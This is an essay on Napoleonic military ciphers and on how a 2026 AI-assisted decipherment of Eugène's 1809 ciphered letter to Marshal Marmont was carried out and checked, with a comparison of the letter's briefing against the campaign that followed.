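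A small table, however, would fit on one sheet, and a clerk could soon learn its most common signs. Staff disliked complicated or unfamiliar ciphers. Cryptiana relates that in 1646 the Habsburg envoy in Constantinople resisted a new one because he expected "irreparable confusion and hindrance" and had no time to use any cipher that he and his copyist were not used to. A few years earlier he had sent a report using only the numbers for letters, not those for words, whereas Eugène's clerk did use the word-signs.

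Hand-drawn symbols were harder to use than numbers because two clerks could draw the same symbol differently. GPT-6 Astra at first distinguished 175 marks in the photograph and later merged them into 155. Marmont's staff had the key and the original letter, which was sharper than the photograph, but they too had to decide whether a slightly different stroke was a new sign or untidy handwriting.

The clerk also enciphered nearly everything, leaving only the opening line and one word within the cipher in clear, a total of 74 letters or about 5% of the letter. This was careful by the standards of Napoleon's army, where, according to Lehning (2020) in *Le déclin de l'art de chiffrer sous Napoléon*, enciphering only the secret parts of a message was almost systematic. Words left in clear can reveal the meaning of the signs next to them. In a dispatch of 1813, a clerk left "en ne laissant" ("leaving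 only") in clear before the sign 15, and Lehning points out that an enemy could guess that 15 meant *à*.

The clear word CONSEQUENT has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In French it almost always follows *par*, in the phrase "par conséquent" ("consequently"), so an enemy could guess that the sign or signs before it stood for *par*. Nobody has explained why the clerk left the word in clear. It may have been a slip, since the word contains no secret and enciphering it would have taken only ten signs. Single letters serve as cipher signs elsewhere in the text, so Marmont's staff had to notice that these ten spelled a word.

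The break at the end of the first line was a bigger mistake because it falls mid-sentence. After "my letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of this month", a reader familiar with French military letters would expect something about the orders they contained, and the cipher continues that way. If the clerk had finished the sentence in clear and begun the cipher with the next one, he would have revealed only that the earlier letters carried the emperor's orders, which an enemy would have assumed anyway.

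Reusing the table was riskier still. Each additional letter in the same cipher would have given the Austrians more text to compare, and once they had the key, they could have read all the earlier letters they had captured. The heading of Tant's table suggests that only Eugène and Marmont shared it. If so, losing it would not have exposed Napoleon's correspondence with his other generals.

In a post on X quoted by Linternaute, Church says the cipher is not difficult in itself and that cryptographers could easily have broken it with enough time and energy. But Eugène only needed it to protect the letter for a short time, because armies were moving throughout the spring. Davout had already left Bayreuth when the Austrians invaded Bavaria on 10 April. If the Austrians had captured the letter at the end of March, they would have had less than two weeks to break the cipher before some of the letter's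 most valuable information was out of date.

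## Ciphers in Napoleon's armies

Napoleon's generals had two kinds of cipher table, a small cipher and a great cipher. Kerckhoffs writes in his 1883 study *La cryptographie militaire* that they used both to correspond with each other and with army headquarters. He calls the small cipher the "chiffre banal". In older French, a "banal" mill or oven was one that a whole village shared, so the name suggests that many officers held the same small table.

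According to Hansky's *A dispatch from the French Minister of War Clarke to General Caffarelli* (2021), the great cipher that the French used in Spain had about 1,200 entries for words, syllables, letters and places. The French later added rivers, towns and commanders for the war there, bringing the total to 1,400. The known small ciphers had about 150 to 300 entries, and Lehning says some may have replaced only the letters of the alphabet.

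A clerk using a great cipher had to search through more than a thousand entries, but the cipher was much harder to break because most of its numbers occurred too rarely to give an enemy many clues. Hansky writes that the French used it only between Napoleon and the generals commanding his armies.

Historians have written little about these systems. Cavarroc's *Les articles consacrés au chiffre dans la revue historique des armées* lists the journal's articles on ciphers from 1946 to 1986. The only one about the Empire is Vilcoq's six-page article of 1969, which included the photograph of the Marmont letter. The earlier specialist was Étienne Bazeries, an officer who showed in 1890 that the French army's cipher of the time was breakable. His *Les "chiffres" de Napoléon Ier pendant la campagne de 1813* (1896) published documents on the siege of Hamburg. He followed it with a longer history of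 ciphers, *Les Chiffres secrets dévoilés* (1901).

### The small ciphers

Part of one small cipher survives in ARCSI's *Petit chiffre de 1813*. It consists of numbers, up to at least 280, which stand for letters (E is 53), syllables (*re* is 126), whole words (*direction* is 75) and places. Some numbers have two meanings, so the reader had to choose from the context. For example, 67 can be the syllable *di* or the word *division*, and 126 can also be *retraite* ("retreat"). Double meanings kept the table short, but an officer could have misread an order.

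Most of the place names in the fragment are Polish, such as Pultusk and Zakroczym, and several are villages around the fortress of Thorn. They would have been useful early in 1813, when the French were retreating through Poland, but by autumn the main armies were fighting in Saxony.

ARCSI's *Code inconnu* is a table whose owner nobody has identified. It has numbers for Ciudad Rodrigo and Badajoz, fortresses on the Spanish side of the Portuguese border, so it probably comes from the war in Spain. Its columns start at 1, 101 and 201, which suggests about 300 entries. Some common items have more than one number. For example, *le* can be written as 18 or 111, and a full stop as 113 or 202.

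Marmont took command of the Army of Portugal in May 1811. Church cited a note on Tomokiyo's website that Marmont was using a code of only about 150 entries that year, and inferred that the cipher of the 1809 letter was probably not large either. The 1811 code was probably the 150-number table that the British called the Portuguese code. George Scovell, an officer on Wellington's staff, reportedly broke it in two days.

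Some small ciphers had very few users. Cryptiana's *Transcoding of Message in Code by Napoleon's General (1812)* (2021) mentions a reconstructed key for one used by Marmont and his aide-de-camp, Jardet. Such a table was hardly "banal" in Kerckhoffs's sense, but its loss would have exposed only the letters between those two men, an advantage over a more widely shared table.

### The Clarke dispatch of 19 October 1812

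Henri Clarke, the minister of war, was in charge of the great cipher in Paris in 1812 while Napoleon was in Russia. On 19 October, the day Napoleon left Moscow, Clarke wrote to General Caffarelli, who commanded the French Army of the North in Spain. Caffarelli was marching with about 10,000 men to help drive Wellington away from Burgos. Clarke told him that Marshal Soult had joined King Joseph, Napoleon's brother, and that their armies were probably on their way north.

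Most of the dispatch is in ordinary French. Clarke's clerk enciphered only three passages, with a total of 27 numbers:

| Hidden words | Meaning | Numbers used |
|---|---|---|
| demandé quelques jours de repos après lesquels | asked for some days' rest, after which | 10 |
| du dix aux douze aux plus tard | from the 10th to the 12th at the latest | 7 |
| le Tage en se dirigeant par Tarancon | the Tagus, going by way of Tarancón | 10 |

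The river Tagus has its own number, 1383, but the clerk had to build Tarancón from four pieces: *ta*, *ra*, *n* and *con*. He wrote *dirigeant* as "direct" and "ant", making "directant", which is not a French word. Hansky suggests that the clerk could not find the right syllables. The clerk also used two numbers for *aux*, 58 and 703, so even whole words could have homophones in the great cipher.

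The ordinary French around these passages reveals a good deal about their content. The second comes after a statement that the armies "could have set out", so an enemy would expect a date next. The third follows "to move to", so it must begin with a place. Someone who already suspected that the French were heading for the Tagus could have tried that name for 1383 and looked for the same number in other captured letters.

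The recipient glued a slip of paper with the plaintext of all three passages to the bottom of the dispatch. Someone also enciphered the same words with another table and wrote the new numbers in the margin. A note beside them identifies this table as no. 29. The original numbers come from table no. 24, which Jean-François Bouchaudy found in the French military archives. Anyone who got hold of the paper could have learned parts of both tables. A coded letter from Napoleon about the evacuation of Moscow, which Dawn reported was coming up for auction in 2012, was filed just as carelessly, with its deciphered text.

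Hansky thinks the second version may have been for Caffarelli's division commanders. But he also says that only Napoleon and the army commanders used the great cipher, and Tomokiyo judges from the numbers that table 29 was about as large as table 24. These claims are hard to reconcile. Either more officers had large tables than Hansky allows, or the second version was for another army.

The enciphered information had little value. The dates were wrong, since Soult left on 15 October and Joseph on the 17th. Hansky estimates that dispatches between Paris and the armies in Spain took at least eight or nine days, and Wellington gave up the siege of Burgos two days after Clarke wrote, so the siege was probably over before the letter arrived.

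### Berthier's order of 17 September 1813

Marshal Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, sent this order from Peterswald in Bohemia a month before the battle of Leipzig. The recipient, also a marshal, was almost certainly Augereau, whose corps was at Würzburg. Berthier ordered him to march to the river Saale as soon as possible, leaving only a garrison behind, and then to hold the river crossings and drive off enemy raiders.

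Lehning prints two copies of the order. In one, the clerk left only "L'empereur ordonne que" ("the Emperor orders that") in clear and enciphered the rest in nearly 190 numbers. In the other, the clerk enciphered only the places and a few other phrases, in 64 numbers. The army often sent an order in several copies, and an enemy who captured two that were enciphered differently could learn more than from two identical ones.

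In Lehning's reconstruction, an enemy begins with the copy that is mostly unenciphered. After the order for the marshal to move "le plus tôt possible" ("as soon as possible") come the numbers 167, 138 and 169, which probably spell *sur* ("towards") and so give S, U and R. Near the end, the marshal is ordered to march in a straight line by way of one town to another. The first town's name has U and R just before its last letter, which in Germany suggests a name ending in *-burg* and adds B and G.

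He then turns to the other copy, where the same sentences are in numbers. Because "vous vous" is in clear in the first copy, he knows what the first seven numbers of the second must mean. From them he gets the values for V, O and the pair VO. With these he can read the first town as Coburg, and he guesses from a map that the second is Jena, since its name ends in A. Each new value makes the next easier to find, until he has deciphered the whole order.

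| Plaintext | Copy mostly in clear | Copy mostly in cipher |
|---|---|---|
| vous vous | in clear | 175 138 167 164 90 138 167 |
| sur la Saale | 167 138 169 106 171 15 117 | 174 169 106 171 15 117 |
| Coburg | 40 35 138 169 81 | 6 90 35 138 169 81 |
| Iéna (Jena) | 87 53 91 | 119 53 115 15 |

The two clerks divided words differently. In Coburg, one enciphered the syllable *co* as 40, while the other enciphered the two letters separately as 6 and 90. This variety normally protects a cipher, but an enemy with both copies could have compared them and seen that the two versions meant the same thing.

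The surviving fragment of the small cipher of 1813 confirms Lehning's solution. It gives 53 for E, 169 for R, 106 for *la* and 117 for *le*, as the order requires. One copy of the order also has 75 for *direction*, while the other begins the word with 67 and 126, which are *di* and *re* in the table. The fragment cannot simply be a reconstruction from this order, because it includes Pultusk and other places that the order does not mention. Berthier's clerks were therefore using the small cipher, whose entries for Polish villages were of no use for spelling Saale, Coburg or Jena.

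The wording also differs slightly. The copy mostly in clear has "son principal but" ("his main aim"), while the other, deciphered with the same values, has "votre principal" ("your main"). The clerks therefore did not both follow the same text word for word, though the order is the same.

### Did French cipher skill decline?

Lehning blames the Revolution for such mistakes. French cryptography had been excellent in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, first under the Rossignols, a family of royal cipher experts. In 1789 the public's grievances included the *cabinet noir* ("black chamber"), the office that secretly opened and deciphered letters. The revolutionaries closed it, and Lehning thinks that skills the experts had passed down for generations were lost as a result. He adds that the officers who used Napoleon's ciphers reduced even the great ciphers to the strength of small ones.

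His main evidence is Scovell's work for Wellington. Scovell's corps of guides had to carry British messages as well as intercept and decipher French ones, and its men needed to know French, Spanish and English. Spanish guerrillas made the roads so dangerous that French couriers could travel safely only with large escorts. Scovell spent months reconstructing much of the great cipher from the dispatches the guerrillas captured. Wellington wanted only the contents and let him keep the originals. The National Archives in London now hold 41 of them, along with Scovell's table.

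This shows that French clerks were careless, but not that their tables were bad. Hansky considers the great cipher quite safe in itself. The French made it vulnerable by leaving so much text unenciphered and using the same table for too long. They changed it only after the battle of Vitoria in June 1813, when Wellington's troops captured Joseph's copies. They also lost far more letters than they would have in a friendlier country, and sending duplicates by different routes gave the guerrillas more chances to intercept one.

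The French did replace some tables sooner. According to Spyscape's *Napoleon's Spy Games*, a code for Marshal Davout lasted only from late August to early December 1813. Davout was in Hamburg, far from the other French armies, so it must have been hard to send him new tables.

Ciphers could also be stolen, however well their tables were designed. Kerckhoffs writes that a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots recover the fortresses of Mequinenza and Lérida.

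There is also good evidence that the French still knew how to break ciphers. On 24 June 1806 Napoleon told Eugène to keep sending him copies of an archbishop's letters from Rome to Dresden. He wrote that his people in Paris had found the cipher, "so that we can read them like ordinary writing" (translation printed in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Napoleon Letter*, 2011). Kerckhoffs also writes that the black chamber worked successfully until the revolution of 1830. Eugène therefore knew from his own experience, three years before the Marmont letter, that a captured cipher letter might not stay secret.

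Lehning may still be right about the army, since codebreakers in Paris could be very good while clerks in the field were careless. Kerckhoffs offers some support. Citing the military historian Bardin, he writes that in the eighteenth century generals on the frontiers or in enemy country received their orders only in cipher. But in 1814, when Napoleon wanted to gather his scattered garrisons into one army, Clarke and Berthier sent out the orders in plain French, and the enemy captured most of them. Bardin exaggerated in thinking that this neglect might have decided the fate of France, because a cipher would have hidden the contents of the orders but would not have stopped the enemy from capturing the couriers.

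Others saw the problem as older than the Revolution or not specifically French. General Jules Lewal, who wrote on tactics in the 1870s, said the French army had always lacked a cipher that was both easy and safe. Arboit, in *L’émergence d’une cryptographie militaire en France*, accepts that French cryptology had declined since the Revolution. In 1870 the general staff could offer Marshal Bazaine only an old diplomatic code with no military vocabulary. But Arboit adds that all the armies of that time had similar trouble, perhaps the Germans most of all. A procedural mistake like that of Berthier's clerks also exposed the German Lorenz machine in the Second World War, as Lehning himself points out, so the clerks' mistake is hardly proof of a French decline.

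Lack of time is a simpler explanation for the partial enciphering. Hansky thinks clerks left most of a dispatch in clear to save work. The Berthier order shows how much work they could save, since one clerk had to write about three times as many numbers as the other.

Kerckhoffs discusses a similar argument, made by some officers of his day, that orders in war need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resisted for that long was good enough. He disagreed because a besieged commander's report to the army coming to rescue him stays sensitive for much longer, and because an enemy who has broken one message can read every later one in the same key at once. The war in Spain supports his view. The dates in the Clarke dispatch soon lost their value, but each captured dispatch could help Scovell read the next.

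Lehning's case is therefore strongest on the French army's habits. He does not compare that army with the Austrian army or others of the time, as he would need to do to show that France had fallen behind.

### Where the Marmont letter fits

The Marmont letter's cipher is small, with 155 signs. It is close in size to the table Marmont used in 1811 and about a ninth the size of the great cipher in Spain. The letter's purpose is also consistent with a small cipher, since headquarters used one in the Berthier order to write to a distant commander about a campaign.

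| Table | Size | Kinds of sign | What the signs stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmont letter, 1809 | 155 signs | numbers, letters and symbols | letters, SS and 29 words |
| Small cipher of 1813 | at least 280 | numbers | letters, syllables, words and places |
| Great cipher in Spain, 1812 | 1,200, later 1,400 | numbers | letters, syllables, words and places |

The 1809 cipher was simpler than the small cipher of 1813. Except for the doubled S, it seems to have had no signs for parts of words, and Eugène's clerk had to spell out Laibach, which had its own number, 232, in the 1813 table. The 1809 table did, however, have more homophones.

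The invented symbols are the table's most unusual feature, because the other army tables described here use only numbers. Arboit writes that graphic symbols were widespread in traditional ciphers but became unusable with the telegraph, because Morse code cannot represent them. Someone in Milan may therefore have designed this table in an older style, without a model from the ministry in Paris. That would also explain why a cipher for two generals had no sign for *armée*, but there is no direct evidence of where it was made.

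The clerk's thoroughness is also unusual if partial enciphering was as common as Lehning says, though it was not unique, since one copy of Berthier's order has only four words of the message in clear. If Eugène sent the Marmont letter in duplicate, as he had sent his instructions in January, his clerks could have made the same mistake as Berthier's clerks did. Two copies with different homophones would have shown an enemy which signs stood for the same letter, even without any clear text.

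No published source shows anyone other than Eugène and Marmont using this cipher. It looks more like the private table that Marmont later shared with Jardet than a "banal" cipher, which many officers may have held. Tant may have taken his letter values from another document in the same cipher, and if so, that document could show whether anyone else had the cipher.

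## How the letter survived, was read in 2026 and was checked

The only published image of the Marmont letter is a photograph from 1969. Lieutenant-Colonel Vilcoq printed it in his article on the ciphers of the First Empire, on a plate after page 24 of the *Revue historique des Armées*. Persée, a French archive of academic journals, later put the issue online, and Church worked from its scan of the plate.

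Neither Church nor the press says where the manuscript is now. Vilcoq was an army officer writing in an army journal, so the French military archives at Vincennes, outside Paris, are the obvious place to look, but he could also have photographed a privately owned letter.

The sheet would be worth finding because its paper, folds and seal could show whether this copy ever left Milan. It might even have the plaintext written on it, as Clarke's dispatch of 1812 does. A plaintext written by one of Marmont's staff would quickly confirm or correct the 2026 reading.

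### Why nobody read it sooner

Church's subtitle calls the letter "unread for 217 years", but 57 years would be a fairer figure. The longer count starts in 1809, when Marmont's staff had the key and could have read the letter if it reached them. Outside codebreakers had nothing to work on until 1969, and after that only if they came across a six-page article in a French military journal.

Satoshi Tomokiyo put the letter on Cryptiana's list of unsolved ciphers as "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)". His entry described the type of cipher and quoted the opening line in ordinary French, but left out the 24 rows of cipher.

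This problem stopped Daniel Bourdeau, who could not find the ciphertext published anywhere. According to Church, Bourdeau had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from such lists in a few weeks, apparently with the help of AI models. DeepTech dates his attempt on the Marmont letter to 15 September 2026. He noted, "There is nothing to work on". Church overstates the importance of this note by calling it "the standing verdict on this cipher". It was three days old when Church published his solution, and it was about the missing text, not the strength of the cipher.

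Both things he needed were already online: the plate on Persée and Daniel Tant's partial key on ARCSI's website. The News International reports that nobody had connected the key with this letter before. The letter's heading misspells "Marmont" as "Grammont", which probably made the connection harder to make, since a search for the correct name would not find it.

Church thinks the real obstacle was the time required, since few people would spend weeks on a poor scan from an old journal. Historians "have more important problems to solve", he told Agence France-Presse, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). His explanation seems right. The wrong date of 1807 also made the letter look less interesting than it was, because it placed the letter in a quiet year in Dalmatia rather than on the eve of a war.

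### Six hours of GPT-6 Astra

Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, had never broken a cipher before. He got the idea from a post by Carter Leffen, a developer who had used GPT-6 Astra to read a 1941 German army message enciphered on the Enigma machine. Church then looked on Cryptiana for a cipher to break and found Bourdeau's notes there. He told Agence France-Presse that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

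| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| About 11 September | Church sees Leffen's post |
| 15 September | Bourdeau gives up for lack of a text |
| 18 September | Church publishes his write-up and files |
| 30 September | Church announces the result on X |
| 1 October | DeepTech reports that Tomokiyo has checked the solution |
| 2 to 24 October | More press reports, including Live Science, Linternaute and The Straits Times |

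If DeepTech's date for Bourdeau's attempt is correct, Church published at most three days after reading the notes. The press reported the story only after his post on X.

Live Science reports that Church gave the model one prompt and one image and had a result six hours later. He said he "didn't believe it at first" because everyone has seen a model make outrageous claims. Live Science's description is fair but omits the other material GPT-6 Astra used. The model worked with Tant's table, which Linternaute says it found through its own searches, and with a collection of French books, which helped it judge what normal French looks like. The six hours were mainly the model's running time. According to DeepTech, Church then spent several more evenings checking the history and preparing files so that others could repeat the work.

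Nobody had transcribed the letter before, so the model had to do that first. While it was merging its original 175 kinds of sign into 155, its count of all the signs in the letter also fell, from 1,320 to 1,300. Merging kinds of sign does not change the number of signs in a text, and Church's outline does not explain the drop. The model may have originally counted two parts of one symbol as separate signs.

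Tant's values covered a third of the letter, and GPT-6 Astra inferred the rest of the key from the letter itself.

### Why the key is very probably right

Claims that an AI model has solved an old cipher deserve suspicion, and Tomokiyo gives one reason on his blog at Cryptiana (2026). Jim Sanborn's sculpture *Kryptos*, at CIA headquarters, has four encrypted passages, the last of which nobody has broken. People sent Sanborn so many "meaningless" AI-generated solutions that he began to charge $50 for each submission.

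More recently, Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Anthropic's model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The claim is still in dispute, and the first reader to comment linked to a file labelled as a refutation.

Both texts are much shorter than the Marmont letter. The last passage of *Kryptos* has 97 characters and the other cipher has two lines. With so little text, many different keys can produce something that resembles language, so it is hard to prove that one of them is right.

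In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how to estimate how long a cipher text must be before only one key should give sensible text. This length depends on the number of possible keys and on how predictable the language is. Choosing one of 26 letters for a sign takes about 4.7 bits of information, so a key for 155 signs takes about 730 bits. French, like English, has roughly 3 bits of predictability per letter, because of patterns such as U following Q. Dividing 730 by 3 gives a threshold of about 240 signs, and the letter to Marmont is more than five times as long. Even if each sign could stand for any of a thousand letters and words, the threshold would be only about 500 signs.

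Counting repeated signs gives the same result more concretely. Apart from Tant's 33 values, the model had to find values for 122 signs, which occur 865 times. It could choose a convenient value for each sign only once. In the other 743 places the value was already fixed, and the text still had to be French.

Church told Live Science that the solution was "mechanically testable" and that there was "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key could give coherent text that also fitted the history. He is surely right about the key as a whole.

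Tant's values make a wrong key even less likely. He had published them before Church began, so the new values had to complete words that his had already partly spelled. False values would have conflicted with his throughout the letter.

The start of the cipher also provides a small check on the decipherment. The clerk switched to cipher in mid-sentence, so the first deciphered words had to continue the opening line in grammar and sense, and they do. The letter's list of armies matches Napoleon's order of 16 March, which is stronger evidence because the order is a separate document.

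### Where individual words could be wrong

A key can be right overall and still contain mistakes. An Enigma key consists of a few machine settings, each of which affects much of the message. But in the Marmont cipher every sign has its own value, so the letter would still read well if 150 values were right and five were wrong.

Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* proposes classifying ciphers by how far anyone can confirm a claimed solution, rather than by how they work. The same question is useful for the individual signs within a cipher, because the sign for a common letter, which appears dozens of times, is easy to confirm, while a sign that appears only once may be impossible to confirm.

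The scan's low resolution adds to the problem. It measures 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, about a quarter as many pixels as an ordinary office scan of an A4 sheet. Church calculates that this gives roughly nineteen pixels per sign. Many of the signs are two-digit numbers, so each digit is fewer than ten pixels wide, and at that size a 1 and a 7 in hurried handwriting can look much the same.

Not every mistake in reading the image would damage the text, however.

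| Mistake | Effect on the text | Would it be noticeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two versions of one sign as two signs | None, since both get the same letter | No, but the total of 155 would be too high |
| Counting two different signs as one | A wrong letter wherever one of them occurs | Yes, if both are fairly common |
| Giving a common sign the wrong value | Wrong letters in dozens of places | Yes |
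| Giving a sign that occurs once the wrong value | One wrong letter or word | Perhaps not |

The first row results from how the cipher works. A letter of the alphabet can have several signs, so an extra one does no harm. The deciphered text is therefore more certain than the number of signs in the key.

Church responds to the problem of the image by saying that the model kept going back to the image. Whenever a new value for a sign improved the French in one place, the model checked that value against every other occurrence of the sign and kept it only if it worked in all of them. This is a good safeguard for common signs, but it gets weaker as signs get rarer, and it can't test a sign that occurs only once.

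Even two occurrences of a sign can be too few to establish its meaning. In 2025 Tomokiyo reconstructed a Venetian cipher of 1552, and he describes on Cryptiana how he read one sign as *in*, which seemed to fit both "Domino" and "in Italiano". He had nearly finished when he found that the sign meant *no*, which also occurs in both phrases.

### The five uncertain signs

Press coverage of the "soft spots" that Church lists focused mainly on the five signs that occur only once. Antipov (2026) reports in *Историки ждали больше двух веков. GPT-6 Astra за 6 часов расшифровала письмо* that each has alternative readings, which could slightly change individual words but not the general sense. Neither he nor The News International identifies the words that contain these signs.

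Five signs out of 1,300 is less than half a percent, but how much they matter depends on where they are. In a long word like *connaissance*, the other letters leave no doubt about the missing one. Short words are riskier because *nos* ("our") and *vos* ("your") differ by a single letter. The troop strengths are fairly safe if, as seems likely, the clerk spelled them out. The French words for the tens from 20 to 80 all differ from each other by more than one letter, so one bad sign could not turn 30,000 Poles into 40,000.

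The signs for whole words have a different weakness, because the only evidence for each reading is that the word fits the sentences around it, and sometimes two words fit equally well. Tant's list of words includes both *pas* and *point*, and in French of this period either could complete a negative. Confusing them would change the text but not its meaning. Confusing *le* and *ce* ("the" and "this") would be similar. Such doubts matter to someone studying Eugène's exact wording, but not to a historian who only wants to know what he told Marmont.

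### Did expectations shape the reading?

Marmont's memoirs were an odd choice as a sample of French for this letter, since the published edition includes Eugène's letters to him from the same month. But the letter's contents did not come from the memoirs, because, according to Antipov, Church ran a search without them and got the same reading.

However, that second run tested only the search for the key. GPT-6 Astra also read the signs from the image, decided which were the same, and settled doubtful readings, and Church could not remove what it had learned in training. Its training data probably included Napoleon's published letters, perhaps including the order of 16 March. Where a blurred sign could be read in two ways, this might have led the model to choose the reading that agreed with the order.

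The phrase "rassemblement de canailles" deserves the most suspicion on these grounds, because anyone who knew of the gap in the printed order would want to fill it. But the reading *canailles* looks reliable. The word is not in Tant's list, so the clerk presumably had to spell out all nine letters, and the signs for common letters such as A, L and S must also make sense in the rest of the text. Even if one of the nine signs were doubtful, no other word would make sense there.

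There is also some evidence that nobody polished the text to make it fit. In the version that Linternaute prints, Eugène promises news of "la position d'armées françaises et alliées". This is slightly odd, because he then lists the armies one by one, so *des armées* would be more natural. *De* and *des* are separate entries in Tant's list, so the clerk may have picked the wrong sign, or the model may have given a sign the wrong value. Linternaute could also have introduced the error, since its copy adds an S to *courant* in the opening line. If the error is in Church's text, it counts in his favour, because a model that was only producing plausible French would easily have got this right.

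### Who has checked it

Church published the transcription, the table of signs and a script that regenerates the reading from them. Anyone can run the script to confirm that he applied the same key to every line. The script can't detect errors in the transcription, because they produce the same wrong letters every time it runs. Finding them requires comparing the transcription with the plate, which is tedious but possible and doesn't require trusting GPT-6 Astra.

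Linternaute remarks that a decipherment by an AI is not historical proof. A decipherment by a person would not be proof either if they kept the key secret, but historians can examine this one sign by sign.

Tomokiyo is the only outside specialist known to have reviewed the solution. Church asked him to verify it, and Tomokiyo then marked the letter as solved on Cryptiana. He is a patent engineer by profession but has reconstructed many historical ciphers, including French ones, and had no obvious reason to be lenient. He told Agence France-Presse that he had "mixed feelings" about AI solving such hard problems so easily.

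No published account describes what he checked. He may have gone through the whole transcription or only confirmed that the key gives sensible French. He was also busy, because AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since the middle of September. His approval makes a false solution very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that individual signs were read correctly.

The recent AI solution of Leffen's Enigma message is about as well supported as this one, since Frode Weierud, who runs the Crypto Cellar website, confirmed both the plaintext and the key. Another solution by GPT-6 Astra, of a German radio message from 1918, is disputed. DeepTech reports that the dates of the key and the message do not quite match and that nobody has independently reproduced the result.

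Nobody appears to have made a second reading of the Marmont letter from the plate. It would be most useful if done by someone who had not seen Church's transcription. Where the two readings agreed, the image would be clear enough to trust, and where they differed, the signs could be added to the five already considered ambiguous. The News International's report of 24 October mentions no correction to the reading and still gives the number of ambiguous signs as five.

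## How the briefing compared with the war that followed

The war began on 10 April 1809, about two weeks after Eugène's headquarters wrote the Marmont letter. Austrian troops crossed the Inn into Bavaria that day, and others invaded Italy. Church compares the letter with these events under the heading "How the forecast held up", but Eugène mostly described where the armies stood and what the Russians were doing in March. He predicted only that Austria would face attacks on every side and was heading for ruin.

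### The armies in Germany and Poland

The strengths in Eugène's list add up to a plausible total. The list gives Lefebvre, Davout, Masséna and Oudinot 220,000 men between them, and World History Encyclopedia puts Napoleon's whole new army in Germany at 230,000. The positions in the list soon went out of date.

| Commander | Position in the letter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre | Munich and Passau | The Austrians pushed the Bavarians back and entered Munich within a week |
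| Poniatowski | On the Vistula, threatening Kraków | An Austrian army invaded the Duchy of Warsaw in mid-April and took its capital |
| Bernadotte | In front of Dresden | He led the Saxons to the Danube, and the Austrians occupied Dresden in June |
| Davout | Bayreuth | He had moved to Regensburg by 10 April and fought at Teugen-Hausen on the 19th |
| Masséna | Ulm and Donauwörth | He marched east to threaten the Austrian rear at Landshut |

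The list may have been accurate for March, since both sides were still moving their troops. According to History of War, the Austrian army received its order to prepare to concentrate on 16 March, the same day Napoleon ordered the briefing.

The entry on Poniatowski is harder to defend. He met the Austrians at Raszyn, outside Warsaw, on 19 April with fewer than 15,000 men, about half the 30,000 Eugène gave. Other soldiers of the Duchy were in Spain or in distant garrisons, so 30,000 was at best the size of the whole army. Poniatowski gave up Warsaw after the battle, then marched into Galicia, the part of Poland that Austria had annexed, while the Austrians were busy in the Duchy. He did enter Kraków, but only in mid-July.

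### The attack on every side

Eugène's prediction contradicted what he had told Marmont on 14 March, when he wrote that Napoleon did not intend to attack. Napoleon may have changed his mind, but his instructions of 30 March suggest that he was still waiting for the Austrians to move. Marmont therefore probably could not rely on the simultaneous attack.

In April it was Austria that attacked on several sides, invading Bavaria, Italy and the Duchy of Warsaw within about five days as the Tyroleans rose against their Bavarian rulers. Napoleon recovered quickly in Germany. His troops won a series of battles between 19 and 23 April, ending with the capture of Regensburg, and he entered Vienna on 13 May.

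By early June the military situation was much closer to the one Eugène had described. Napoleon was in Vienna, Eugène had entered Austria from Italy, Marmont had broken out of Dalmatia, the Poles held much of Galicia and a Russian army was crossing the border. The north, on the Saxon side, was the only place where the Austrians were still attacking. The prediction had largely come true, but more than two months after the letter and only after the French had recovered from a bad start.

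Even then, Austria's ruin was not certain. On 21 and 22 May Archduke Charles beat Napoleon at Aspern-Essling, when the French tried to cross the Danube near Vienna. Napoleon won the decisive battle at Wagram on 5 and 6 July by bringing his armies together instead of attacking from all directions. Davout, Masséna, Oudinot, Bernadotte, Eugène and Marmont were there, along with one of Lefebvre's Bavarian divisions. In the peace treaty of 14 October Austria lost its entire coast and more than three million subjects. The Habsburg monarchy survived this heavy defeat and helped bring Napoleon down four years later.

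### The 80,000 men of the army of Friuli

Historians usually put Eugène's whole army that spring at around 70,000 men, so his figure of 80,000 was perhaps a seventh too high. The name "army of Friuli" was more misleading. On 18 April Eugène told Marmont that when the war began his army had been on both banks of the Adige, with "peu de force dans le Frioul" (few troops in Friuli). The Adige is well over 100 kilometres west of Udine, the main town of Friuli.

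This mattered to Marmont because he would have expected to meet the army of Italy in Friuli. The letter could have led him to imagine 80,000 men at the head of the Adriatic, ready to advance towards him. Eugène may have copied the figure from Paris, but he must have known where his own divisions were.

The dispersal of Eugène's troops soon contributed to a defeat. Archduke John, another of the emperor's brothers, led the Austrian invasion, and Eugène attacked him at Sacile on 16 April without waiting for all his troops. He had about 37,000 men there, less than half the number in the letter, and lost some 6,500 of them, many as prisoners. He understated the defeat when he told Marmont that the result "n'a pas été à mon avantage" (was not to my advantage). It forced him back behind the Piave and later to the Adige.

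The French victories in Bavaria rescued Eugène. With Napoleon marching on Vienna, John had to withdraw, and Eugène followed. On 3 May Eugène wrote from Vicenza that the Austrians had been in flight for two days, and on the 8th he forced a crossing of the Piave. According to History of War's *Combat near Laybach, 22 May 1809*, he then split his army, following John north-east himself and sending General Macdonald to Trieste. Macdonald took the port and went on to Laibach, where a large Austrian force surrendered on 22 May almost without a fight. On 14 June Eugène, with 35,000 to 40,000 men, beat John at Raab in Hungary.

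Eugène's army therefore did what the letter promised in the end, but it could not have helped Marmont for most of April and early May.

### The Russians

The letter's least accurate statement was that the Russians were marching against Austria. In late March, Russian troops were at most gathering near the Galician border. The Erfurt convention of 12 October 1808 obliged Russia to declare against Austria only if Austria went to war with France, which it had not yet done.

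Alexander was still in no hurry once the war began. Russia was already fighting Sweden and the Ottoman Empire, and he did not want to destroy Austria for Napoleon's benefit or see the Poles grow stronger. Prince Golitsyn's army of more than 30,000 men did not cross into Galicia until 3 June, about ten weeks after Eugène had reported that the Russians were on the march.

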